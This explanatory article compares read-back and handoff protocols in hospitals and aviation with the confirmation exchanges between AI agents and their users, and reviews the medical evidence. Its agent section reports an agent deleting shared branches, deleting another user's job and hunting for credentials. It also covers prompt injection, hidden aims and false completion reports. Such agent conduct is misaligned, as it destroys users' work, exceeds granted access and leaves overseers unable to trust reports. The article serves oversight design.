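# Closed-loop confirmation between AI agents and the people they act for

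## What is closed-loop confirmation, and where do AI agents use it?

Closed-loop confirmation is an exchange in which one person sends a message, the receiver states what they understood, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Hospital staff, pilots and military radio operators use it where one wrong word or digit can do harm. People now have similar exchanges with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. An agent acts for a principal, the person whose instructions it should follow. The agent may repeat an instruction back, ask permission before acting, or report afterwards what it did. These exchanges look similar on a screen, but they let the principal check different things.

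### The loop in a drug order

In a telephone example from AHRQ's *Tool*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a physician orders amoxicillin, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse records the order in the chart and reads back the drug, dose, interval and duration as a question. The physician answers "Correct." The order is the message, and the nurse's restatement is the read-back (or repeat-back, if nobody has written anything down). In the hearback, the physician listens to the restatement and compares it with the order they meant to give.

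The loop depends on the physician listening to the read-back, but a physician who says "Correct" without listening sounds the same as one who listened. The loop can expose a misheard dose or a slip of the physician's tongue, but not a poor choice of drug. If amoxicillin is wrong for this patient, the nurse can read the order back perfectly and the error still goes through.

The American Hospital Association's training booklet *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) adds a fourth step. A doctor asks a nurse, by name, to inject 1 mg of epinephrine into a vein. The nurse repeats the order, the doctor confirms it, and the nurse then announces that the patient has received the drug. Using the nurse's name assigns the task to one person, and repeating the order lets that person accept it. The doctor learns from the final announcement that the nurse carried out the order, which the first three steps cannot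 show.

### "Clean up old branches"

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from Anthropic's internal log of mistakes its agents have made. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the names it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them.

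Programmers keep a project's files and their earlier versions in a repository, usually managed with a program called Git. A branch is a separate line of work in the repository, where someone can try a change without affecting the main version. It can exist as a local copy on one programmer's computer and as a remote copy on a server the whole team uses. Deleting the local copy affects only that computer, but deleting the remote copy takes the branch away from everyone, and the work on it is lost if no colleague has an up-to-date copy.

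Anthropic describes the request as vague and the deletion as destructive and irreversible, and notes that the user may have meant only the local branches. The request leaves at least three things open: which copies to remove, what counts as old (untouched for months, or already merged into the main version), and whether cleaning up means deleting branches or listing them for the user to choose from. A human colleague given the same request would also have had to guess or ask.

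### Five exchanges between agent and principal

Current agents have five kinds of exchange in which a misunderstanding like this one could come to light.

| Exchange | Who speaks | Who checks | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Agent asks, principal answers | Nobody yet; the answer fills a gap | The principal's own wishes |
| Restated instruction | Agent | Principal | The order the principal gave |
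| Plan approval | Agent | Principal | The goal, and what the principal knows of the work |
| Approval request | Agent | Principal, or a second AI model in their place | What the principal would allow, given the facts about the target |
| Completion report | Agent | Principal | The actual state of the files, accounts or records |

In the branch case, a clarifying question would be "Do you mean the branches on your machine or the ones on the server?" Claude Code has a built-in tool for such questions, and according to Anthropic's documentation, no permission setting approves it automatically. Agent developers try to keep questions rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, for example, gives developers a sample instruction to have the model ask only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. The branch instruction easily meets that standard, but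 an agent that has already taken "branches" to mean remote branches won't notice that any information is missing.

Restating an instruction is the form of confirmation closest to the medical read-back, and voice agents do it in nearly the same way. OpenAI's guidance for developers of voice agents recommends spelling out email addresses and reading account numbers back digit by digit, since an error can be missed when a number is read as a whole. If the user corrects one digit, the agent repeats the entire value, and it looks nothing up until the user has confirmed. Text agents often confirm more loosely. The GPT-5.5 guide suggests opening a long task with a sentence or two that acknowledges the request and states the first step, mainly so that the user isn't left looking at a blank screen. The agent then continues without waiting for a hearback, though a principal who is reading can interrupt.

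In plan approval, the person approves a whole course of action before work starts. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode for Claude Code in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, asks questions and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. In the branch example, a good plan might include the line "delete 30 branches from the shared server that nobody has changed since March." That line would settle all three open points before any branch was deleted.

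An approval request covers a single action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help run scientific computations. The agent proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. It can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval, but it always needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the settings that restrict the agent. It must also get approval before submitting a computation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

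*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such requests in 15 of 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents and found that agents working through typed commands ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task was under way. Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. On most plans, a separate AI model now reviews these actions by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but users who prefer to review actions themselves can choose Manual mode.

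The completion report comes after the work and corresponds to the nurse's announcement that the patient has received the drug. In a customer-service example, OpenAI requires the final answer to list the completed actions and anything that blocked the rest. Some builders use the report to replace the earlier exchanges. A sample instruction that OpenAI published in 2025 for coding with its GPT-5 model tells the agent not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it afterwards, because it can always adjust later. That is sensible for the wording of a draft, but in the branches example the principal would learn what the agent had assumed only after the branches had been deleted.

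### Comparing words with an order, and judging an action

A read-back is easy for the principal to check. They gave the order moments ago and know what they meant, so they need no further facts to notice whether the agent's words match. If the agent asks, "You want me to delete the old branches from the shared server?", a principal who was thinking of their own laptop can object immediately.

In an approval request, the agent has chosen the action, so the principal has to judge something they did not say. They may see a deletion command followed by forty branch names. To judge it, they would have to know that the command affects the server, which colleagues still work on those branches, and whether anyone has another copy. Remembering their own instruction does not help with this and may mislead them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners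 and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests for permission. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not align with the task. Deleting branches aligns with an instruction to clean up branches, so this reasonable rule would not catch the harmful command.

The same study gives reason to doubt that people have the missing facts. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of what agents do as partial or absent. In the survey, 73.0% claimed full understanding, though Salerno and colleagues caution that people usually overrate their own understanding. One interviewee described approving an action expecting it to do one thing, only for the agent to do something else. The approval was sincere, but a read-back could have revealed the mismatch as a difference between what the person and the agent each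 said.

Wang and colleagues see approval more favourably. They argue that instructions such as "fix this bug" are too imprecise for any automatic check to measure actions against, that some of the missing context exists only in the user's head, and that a person who approves an action expresses their intent directly, which is more reliable than having a model infer it. The first two points are persuasive, and the branch case illustrates both. The third holds better when a user writes a rule such as "only allow reading files in this folder", and so knows what it means, than when they click yes on a command the agent wrote. They have then expressed their intent only as far as they understood the command, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe users worn down into "OK-button machines."

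Medical staff also make requests of this kind, and they are trained to include the relevant facts. In an example in AHA's booklet, a nurse phones a doctor to suggest blood tests, but first explains that the patient is 63 and two days past a hip operation, has a fever of 102 and a very red incision, and may be developing an infection. The doctor can then judge the proposal on its merits. A bare command on a screen gives the person approving it little of this context.

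One message can contain both kinds of check. In an example from OpenAI, a customer asks a voice agent to charge their card for the remaining balance, and the agent asks whether it should charge $248.16 to the card on file. The charge and its purpose come from the customer's request, so that part is a read-back. The amount comes from the company's records, and a customer who doesn't know what they owe has to trust that it is correct.

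### What can go wrong, and which exchange could reveal it

An agent can misread the instruction, act on the wrong target, overreach, follow instructions planted in something it reads, pursue its own aims, fail while carrying out the action, or report falsely on what it did. No single exchange could reveal all of these problems, even if the person it acts for is paying attention.

Misreading appears to be the most common problem users notice. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The leading reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command, which is what approval requests are meant to stop. The answers are self-reported and respondents could choose several, so they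 show what developers remember correcting, not how often each fault occurs. A clarifying question, a restated instruction or a plan could each reveal a misreading if the wording is specific, but a restatement like "I'll clean up the old branches now" only repeats the ambiguity in the instruction.

An agent can restate an instruction accurately and still act on the wrong target. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job," meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The read-back "You want me to cancel your job" would have been accurate but would not have exposed the error. The user could have caught it only if the agent had named the job it was about to delete, as an approval request should, and the user had recognised the name as somebody else's.

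In overreach, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the principal would allow. One of Anthropic's agents failed to log in to a service partway through a task and began searching settings files for other credentials it might use. Its restatement of the instruction would have been correct, and its plan probably would have been too, because the login failed later. An approval request could have caught the overreach, but a system that allows all reading without approval would not make one until the agent tried to use what it had found.

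Text in a web page or file can also redirect an agent towards an attacker's purpose after work has begun, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent's earlier restatement of its task cannot reveal this, because it was accurate when the agent made it. An approval request could still expose the hijacking if it shows the action itself, such as sending a file of passwords to an unfamiliar address. The agent's explanation of that action is much less reliable, since the hijacked agent writes it.

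An agent with aims of its own would pose the same problem from the start. In describing auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests each new model for it. Such an agent could restate an order faithfully and present an agreeable plan while intending something else. Only its actions could reveal that intention, so an approval request or a completion report would help to the extent that the principal can see the actions themselves without relying on the agent's description.

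The completion report is how the principal learns that execution failed. If the server refuses to delete six of the forty branches, an honest agent lists those six in the report. If the report is false, none of the five exchanges reveals it, because the principal has only the agent's word, much as the doctor has only the nurse's. Wu and colleagues found that 41% of developers often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but does not show the changes. In the branch example, the principal can similarly check the agent's report against the list of branches on the server.

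## Does read-back reduce errors in medicine?

Read-back probably reduces errors in medicine, mostly mistakes in hearing and writing, but the studies supporting it are weaker than its place in hospital rules suggests. By 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had made read-back a national safety goal. Under that goal, anyone who takes a spoken or telephoned order must write it down or enter it into a computer, then read it back.

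Mishearing an order can do serious harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a physician who telephoned an order for 15 mg of hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug. The nurse heard 50 mg, and the overdose caused a racing heart and a sharp drop in blood pressure. In another case, a physician ordered 5 mg of the antibiotic gentamicin for a premature baby, and the nurse heard 500 mg. A supervisor fetched seven adult vials to make up the dose, and nobody noticed the error until an ambulance crew asked what the baby had received. In both cases, the physician would surely have rejected the dose on hearing the nurse repeat it.

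### Mishearings on the telephone

Hospital laboratories telephone results that need urgent attention, and recipients can mishear those too. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues tested a rule requiring recipients to repeat the result. In 822 calls from laboratories at three health care organisations, the repetition exposed 29 errors (3.5% of calls), which the callers then corrected. Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. Across all the calls, that is about six minutes for each error corrected, which is worthwhile if even a few of those errors would have changed a patient's treatment.

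The rule applied to every call, so the study has no calls without read-back for comparison. It shows that mishearings happen and that read-back catches some of them, but not how many would otherwise have affected a patient. A physician who misheard a result as something impossible might have queried it anyway. The count could also be too low, because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls (6.3%, though the published summary gives 5%). Six errors are too few to show that physicians listen less carefully than other staff.

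### Orders on ward rounds

At Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center in 2006, the error rate for spoken orders fell from 9.1% to zero after residents, who are physicians in training, began reading the orders back. On rounds there, a senior physician speaks the order in the patient's room and a resident types it into the computer. For five days, an attending physician checked each day's orders after rounds, without the residents' knowledge. The hospital then had the resident read back what they had entered before the team left the room, and the attending signed the orders only if they were correct. A second five-day audit, also without the residents' knowledge, found no errors in 75 orders.

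Published accounts differ on the size of the first audit. The hospital's press release, *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero* (Cincinnati Children's), gives 70 orders, which cannot be right, since the reported 9.1% error rate would then mean 6.4 wrong orders. *Readback System Eliminates Errors At Ohio Hospital* (MDedge), a report on the conference poster, gives 7 errors in 77 orders, which is 9.1%. Most of the seven were wrong doses that would not have affected safety, but in two the resident had entered the wrong drug.

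Even with read-back, the hospital could have been making an error in one order out of 25 and still have found none in 75 orders over five days. If each order independently has the same chance *p* of containing an error, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer for small *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 75 orders, it gives 3/75, or 4%.

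The first audit was just as small, and its 7 errors in 77 orders are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference between the audits. If the seven errors had been scattered at random over all 152 orders, all seven would have fallen in the first audit only about once in 130 tries. But that calculation wrongly assumes that orders on a ward are independent. One tired or inexperienced resident could have made several of the seven errors, and a different resident might have been on duty during the second audit.

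The before-and-after design leaves other explanations open too. Residents who know they will have to read an order aloud may type it more carefully, which would be a benefit of the procedure but a different one from catching errors. Attention to a new project may also fade after a week. Michael Vossmeyer, who led the study, called it a "quick-and-dirty" improvement project in Today's Hospitalist's *To prevent ordering errors, one hospital is bringing “read backs” to the bedside* (2006). He warned that someone has to remember to prompt the read-back, and that people remember a necessary step only 85 to 90% of the time even in good conditions.

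In *Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors*, Mailman, Betcher and Semchuk observed rounds in two intensive care units at Regina General Hospital in Canada over 11 weeks in 2016. A physician wrote the orders on a paper chart, and on some rounds a nurse then read them back to the whole team. At least one medication order needed correcting after 11 of the 52 rounds with read-back (21%), compared with 55 of the 72 rounds without it (76%). The average number of errors per round was 0.3 with read-back and 2.0 without. The paper calls these medians, but the median with read-back must have been zero, since 79% of those rounds had no errors.

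The study's main weakness is that the senior physician on each round decided whether to use read-back. Physicians who chose it may have been more careful in other ways, or physicians may have skipped it on the busiest days, when errors are most likely anyway. One pharmacist also collected all the data, helped identify the errors, and knew which rounds had included a read-back. The gap between 21% and 76% is probably too wide for these biases to explain all of it, but they could explain a good part.

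Mailman and colleagues also measured how long read-back took: 34 seconds per patient, or about four minutes for a typical round of seven patients. Afterwards the pharmacist spent 1.1 minutes clearing up errors, compared with 8.6 minutes after rounds without read-back. Read-back therefore saved the pharmacist about 3.5 minutes overall, but it also took four minutes from everyone else on the round. The study did not count the time that nurses and dispensary staff would have lost on faulty orders, so it is unclear whether read-back saved the hospital time overall. The study also did not record how serious the errors were.

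### Does repeating something help a person to know it?

Read-back may also help by making the receiver more likely to take in the message. In 88 simulations, researchers gave recovery-room nurses and anaesthetic assistants several facts about a patient. A crisis then led them to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. Using video recordings, the researchers noted each time someone mentioned one of the facts to the anaesthetist, and whether the anaesthetist read it back, gave another spoken reply such as "okay", or did not reply. Anaesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know a fact if they had read it back, and 3.16 times as likely if they had given another spoken reply, as they were if they had not replied.

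These figures show an association between read-back and knowledge. Nobody assigned the anaesthetists to read back some facts and not others, so something else may have caused both. An anaesthetist who is listening closely is more likely to repeat a fact and to remember it, while one who is busy placing a breathing tube is less likely to do either. Some facts, such as a severe allergy, are also more memorable and more likely to draw a reply. To test whether read-back itself improves knowledge, researchers would have to choose at random which facts the anaesthetist reads back.

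The effect may also be smaller than the factor of 8.27 suggests. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so if 8.27 is a ratio of probabilities, the anaesthetists can have known at most 12% of the facts they did not answer. Studies of this kind often report ratios of odds instead, where the odds are the chance of knowing a fact divided by the chance of not knowing it. If the anaesthetists knew half of the facts they did not answer, an odds ratio of 8.27 would mean that they knew 89% of those they read back, and a ratio of 3.16 would mean that they knew 76% of those they answered in other ways. Most of the gain would then be associated with making any reply at all.

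Simulations may also differ from real emergencies. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues, 2024) draws on recordings of trauma teams at a Swedish hospital in four real cases and four simulated ones. The teams distributed tasks, asked for information and confirmed messages in similar proportions in both settings. But in simulation, answers to requests for information made up 15% of everything said about the patient's condition and treatment, compared with 7% in real cases. Eight cases at one hospital are weak evidence, but they suggest that the way teams talk in simulations is not wholly artificial.

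*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a randomised trial of repeat-back with 575 patients due for planned surgery at seven US veterans' hospitals. All of them went through a computer-based consent discussion, and about half, chosen at random, also had to recount what they had been told. On a test about their own operation, the patients who repeated the information scored 71.4% on average and the others 68.2%. Random assignment makes it likely that repeat-back caused the difference, but the difference is small, equivalent to less than one extra correct answer on a 20-question test.

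Even that small gain may not come from the repetition. Staff spent 2.6 minutes longer with the patients who repeated the information, and extra time spent another way might have helped as much. Staff also knew which group each patient was in. The effect was largest among patients due for surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, at 73.4% with repetition against 67.7% without, but the largest result among several operations is partly due to chance.

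Patients in the trial had to recount the risks of an operation, which requires understanding an explanation. This is harder than a nurse repeating a dose such as "15 milligrams", so the modest result does not contradict the larger effects at Cincinnati and Regina. It does suggest that repeating information adds little when the information is hard to understand.

### Loops left open, or closed too late

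Any benefit also depends on whether staff use read-back. Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, placed an observer within five feet of the physician leading trauma care in a US emergency department. Nurses repeated 73.5% of the spoken drug orders and 61.9% of the orders for blood. The observer later began noting the timing, and 34 of 60 repetitions came after the patient had already received the drug or blood. If those 60 were typical, nurses repeated only about a third of drug orders in time to prevent an error.

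The orders were often too vague to check. Only 14.1% of drug orders included the drug's name, dose and route into the body. Of 100 orders checked for a dose unit, 4 included one. None of the 21 blood orders named both the product and the blood type, and 11 named neither. A nurse who hears "Hang a unit of blood" can repeat it perfectly and still not know which blood to hang. The hospital began the study after an incomplete order led to a young woman with type O-negative blood receiving O-positive blood, a mistake that can endanger a later pregnancy.

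The reported rate of closed loops also depends on how a study defines them. Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition by the nurse. An earlier study of children's trauma care, which they cite, also required the team leader to acknowledge the repetition, and found a closed loop for only 26% of orders. Fornander and colleagues did not require that acknowledgement, but they rejected a bare "yes" as a read-back, because it does not show what the receiver heard.

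Read-back looks more reliable for telephoned laboratory results, at least once someone who can act on the result is on the line. *Critical insights*, a paper on laboratory reporting, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a read-back. Reaching the right person is harder. Harris, Leech and colleagues, in *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, found that at first 49.5% of critical results had no successful read-back within five minutes. That rate fell to 31.3% when staff first called the physician who had most recently written in the patient's record, instead of the one who had admitted the patient. The failure rate at 30 minutes did not change significantly.

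Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, surveyed surgical and anaesthesia staff at a Denver hospital. Of the 92 who replied, 84% agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce errors and improve safety. But 62% named lack of time as a significant barrier, even though read-backs timed at other hospitals took 13 seconds for a telephone call and 34 seconds for a patient's full set of orders. About half of the staff invited did not reply, and they may have been less enthusiastic.

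Training might help teams close the loop more often, but few randomised trials have tested it. For a master's thesis, Aas (2024) searched for such trials and found four, with 197 participants in total. In all four, some teams practised an emergency with a blindfolded participant, who had to rely on speech, while other teams practised without a blindfold. The teams with a blindfolded participant closed the loop more often in most of the trials and made fewer communication errors in two. There was little sign that they performed their medical tasks any better, and Aas rated the certainty of the main result as very low.

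Both groups in these trials practised, so the trials tested the effect of blindfolds and provide very little evidence on whether training in read-back is better than none. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, similar trial at a veterinary hospital, but with only 40 volunteers in ten teams. Larger trials of handoff programmes such as I-PASS, a structured method for transferring patients between clinicians, cannot isolate the effect of read-back because the programmes include several other changes.

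### Missed hearbacks in aviation

Hospitals borrowed read-back from aviation and the military, and studies of air traffic radio have measured how often it fails. Pilots rarely read an instruction back wrongly, but controllers miss many of the errors they make. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) examined 8,444 messages from ten US control towers and found 19 read-back errors, of which controllers failed to notice 7 (37%). *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered controllers who guide aircraft near airports. It found errors in about 1% of read-backs, and 40% of those errors went unnoticed or uncorrected. Controllers of aircraft cruising between airports seem to do better. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues,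 2017) found 9 errors in 1,169 instructions, with 2 uncorrected (22%), and cites a rate of 11% from a similar study in 1993. All these percentages rest on few errors, and 2 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 60%. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) also mentions a study in which controllers left 92% of errors uncorrected, though that study's counting method may explain much of the difference.

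The medical studies above did not measure how often listeners missed an incorrect read-back, and the aviation figures suggest that this matters. If the people on Barenfanger and colleagues' telephone calls had missed 37% of the errors, as the tower controllers did, there would have been about 46 errors in all, of which they caught 29. The share missed on these calls may well be lower, because a laboratory worker on a single call has an easier job than a controller handling several aircraft. But controllers miss errors even though they train for this task and know that lives depend on it.

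### A correct read-back of a wrong order

To check a read-back, the sender only has to compare it with the original message. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a project on automatic monitoring of pilots' read-backs, a controller tells a flight to turn right to heading 330 and the pilot reads back "30". The controller can spot the error by comparing the two numbers, without working out again where the aircraft should go. In another *SCOPE* example, the pilot changes some of the wording but gets the altitude, approach and runway right, and the read-back counts as correct.

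Software can do much of the work of comparing a read-back with the original instruction, without judging whether the instruction was wise. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) describes an automatic system that detected 81% of read-back errors in real air traffic control recordings.

The comparison works best when the message is short and exact. Cardosi and colleagues found that pilots made more read-back errors when instructions contained more pieces of information. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends saying "one six" for 16, since listeners often hear "sixteen" as "sixty". It also recommends reading back from the written or typed order, so that the check covers errors in recording the order as well as in hearing it.

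Errors can still occur after an accurate read-back. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, one recurring problem in aviation is that pilots read an instruction back correctly and then do something else. Similarly, a nurse can repeat the right dose and then draw up the wrong one.

As the amoxicillin example showed, read-back also cannot correct a sender's poor decision, and neither can putting the message in writing. Lennertz and colleagues expect text messages between controllers and pilots to eliminate read-back errors, but point out that a controller can still send the wrong instruction.

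The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a case in which a physician verbally ordered Zosyn, an antibiotic derived from penicillin, for a patient whose record showed a penicillin allergy. Neither the physician nor the nurse knew that the drug was unsafe for this patient, so a read-back would not have exposed the error. The pharmacy had closed, so the nurse took the drug from a night cabinet. The patient received two doses and did not have a reaction.

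To catch an error like this, someone has to compare the order with facts about the patient. Hospitals have other steps for this, such as double checks and prompts to re-enter the patient's identity. A read-back can help indirectly if someone who hears it knows more than the sender. At Regina, for example, a clinical pharmacist was in the room when the nurse read the orders aloud, and could have objected to a drug as well as to a misheard dose. The advisory also recommends that physicians state the purpose of each drug, so the receiver can judge whether the order makes sense for the patient. In the Zosyn case, the pharmacy noticed the conflict with the allergy the next day and told the nurses, and the patient received no more of the drug.

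## What do structured handoffs add to read-back?

A read-back covers one message, such as a drug order. A handoff transfers a whole task, including the information about it and responsibility for it, as when a day physician leaves a patient to a night physician. Structured handoffs specify what the person leaving must cover, and some also require the person arriving to summarise what they heard. Hospitals that adopted I-PASS, the best-studied method, recorded fewer errors afterwards. But randomised trials have not found that I-PASS reduces harm to patients, and it is unclear how much the summary contributes.

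### I-PASS at a change of shift

I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. A teaching example from Washington State University (2025) applies it to a patient with breathing trouble staying in hospital overnight.

The physician going off duty begins with illness severity. AHRQ's labels for this are stable, unstable, and "watcher", and this patient is a watcher, meaning he may get worse. The patient summary then covers why he is in hospital, how treatment has gone, and the weakness in his right leg from an earlier stroke. Knowing about the leg could stop a night physician from mistaking the weakness for a new symptom.

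The action list for the night includes checking the patient's breathing now and at least every four hours, monitoring his pain, and following up on laboratory cultures. According to teaching slides from UMass Chan Medical School (2024), the list should give a timeline, a priority and a clearly responsible person. If there is nothing to do, the physician should say so, since silence could also mean they forgot.

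Contingency plans are written as "if this happens, then do that". For example, if the patient breathes faster or his oxygen level drops, the night physician should repeat the chest X-ray and consider moving him to intensive care. If the cultures show an infection, the physician should adjust the patient's antibiotics. If the patient's condition changes significantly, the physician should update Dr Smith, the blood specialist on duty.

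In the last element, the receiver summarises what they heard, restates the main actions and asks questions. The night physician might say, "He's a watcher because of his breathing. I'll check him now and every four hours, and if he gets worse I'll repeat the X-ray and call Dr Smith. When are the cultures due?"

A summary in the receiver's own words can expose errors that a word-for-word read-back would miss. Suppose the night physician had said, "He's on morphine for pain, and I'll look at his cultures in the morning." Both statements could be correct, but the day physician would notice that the breathing checks were missing. Someone repeating the whole list could include those checks without realising that they mattered most. But a summary always leaves something out. If the night physician doesn't mention the weak leg, the day physician cannot tell whether the night physician thought it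 unimportant or missed it. Doses and telephone numbers therefore still need an exact read-back.

Shahian (2021), in *I-PASS handover system*, notes that ordinary handoffs often include the first three elements but have usually lacked contingency plans and a summary by the receiver.

### SBAR, a format for the sender

SBAR, which began in the US Navy, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Suppose a nurse finds at 3 a.m. that the same patient is breathing faster. The nurse would phone the night physician, report the faster breathing (situation), summarize the patient's history and treatment (background), say that she suspects his lungs are getting worse (assessment) and say that he needs a chest X-ray (recommendation). The earlier call about the feverish hip patient has the same four parts.

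SBAR works well for raising one problem and asking for a decision, whereas I-PASS prepares someone to take over for a whole shift. SBAR's standard form organises only what the sender says and has no step in which the receiver shows what they understood. A German version, ISBAR3, adds a read-back, identification of the people involved and a statement of risks.

### Fewer errors after training

The main study of I-PASS, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), covered nine North American paediatric training programmes. It compared 5,516 admissions before the programmes adopted I-PASS with 5,224 after. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Harm that the reviewers judged unpreventable hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8. That supports the idea that care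 improved, since both kinds of harm would probably have fallen if the later patients had just been healthier. Handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites and rose at one of the other three. According to AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US federal review of structured handoffs, the rate of medication errors did not change. Reading back a single order targets medication errors most directly, so the overall gain probably came from something other than read-back. Other changes at the hospitals could also explain part of the gain, as with the read-back studies at Cincinnati and Regina.

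A later study introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports that major harmful events related to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3, both drops of about 47%. Receivers gave a summary in 83.1% of handoffs, up from 31.4%.

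These figures on harm are weaker evidence than those from the nine programmes, where nurses searched patients' records for errors. In the 32 hospitals, residents reported the events themselves in a survey that 58.6% of them answered, and they knew whether their hospital had adopted I-PASS. A resident who has just trained in better handoffs may be less inclined to blame a handoff when something goes wrong. Harvard Medical School announced that adverse medical events had fallen by nearly half, but the survey covered only events that residents reported and linked to handoffs. The school disclosed in the same announcement that Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan, who created I-PASS and led the study, co-founded and own shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt it, which makes independent trials especially valuable.

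### What the randomised trials found

Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, tested I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. All six began with their usual handoffs and switched to I-PASS at randomly assigned times. Reviewers then searched 1,465 patient records for signs of harm, such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

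Receivers gave a summary in 1.3% of handoffs before the change and 87.6% afterwards, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days in both periods. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so I-PASS could still have had a moderate benefit. A 30% fall like the one in the nine programmes is just outside that range. Physicians did not report better communication either. Before the change, 41.5% agreed that important information was often lost at shift changes, and 44.8% agreed afterwards.

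Parent and colleagues ran a similar trial in eight intensive care units at two US hospitals. According to Shahian, the share of handoffs that left clinicians feeling badly prepared fell from 10.2% to 7.2% with the new method. But PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports no improvement in patients' length of stay in intensive care, their time on a ventilator or how often they needed a breathing tube again. These outcomes depend heavily on how ill the patients are, so a trial could easily miss a benefit from better handoffs. That explanation is less convincing for the Argentine trial, which counted preventable harm directly.

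Shahian offers two further reasons why the Argentine trial might have missed a benefit. Intensive care units are already unusually careful, which leaves less room for improvement. Units waiting for their turn may also have started improving their handoffs early, narrowing the difference between the two periods. The first reason is plausible, but the second cannot explain much about the receiver's summary, because physicians hardly ever gave one before the change. Shahian calls the evidence for I-PASS "overwhelming" and argues that randomised trials are a poor way to study complex social change in hospitals. Even if that is right, before-and-after studies are at least as open to outside influences.

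In the German trial, Verholen, Vogt and colleagues (2021, *Do Digital Handover Checklists Influence the Clinical Outcome Parameters*) tested ISBAR3, the version of SBAR with a read-back. They gave physicians on seven intensive care wards a tablet with either ISBAR3 or a comparison checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance. Among 1,038 patients, the two groups did not differ significantly in organ failure after 48 hours (the main outcome), deaths, length of stay or readmissions. Organ-failure scores in the first 24 hours were worse with ISBAR3, though with only seven wards this may reflect differences between the patients.

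The trial provides little evidence about what a read-back achieves when people use it, because physicians received no training in the ISBAR3 checklist and used it in only 25.4% of possible handovers. The results suggest that supplying a checklist is not enough to change how people hand over.

### How strong is the evidence?

The federal review rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate, and the evidence for SBAR as low. Reviewers had already judged the SBAR evidence to be of low quality, finding benefits in some studies but none in about a third. Staff also found SBAR hard to use as intended. Its use improved greatly only in classrooms, while studies on wards found small or moderate improvements.

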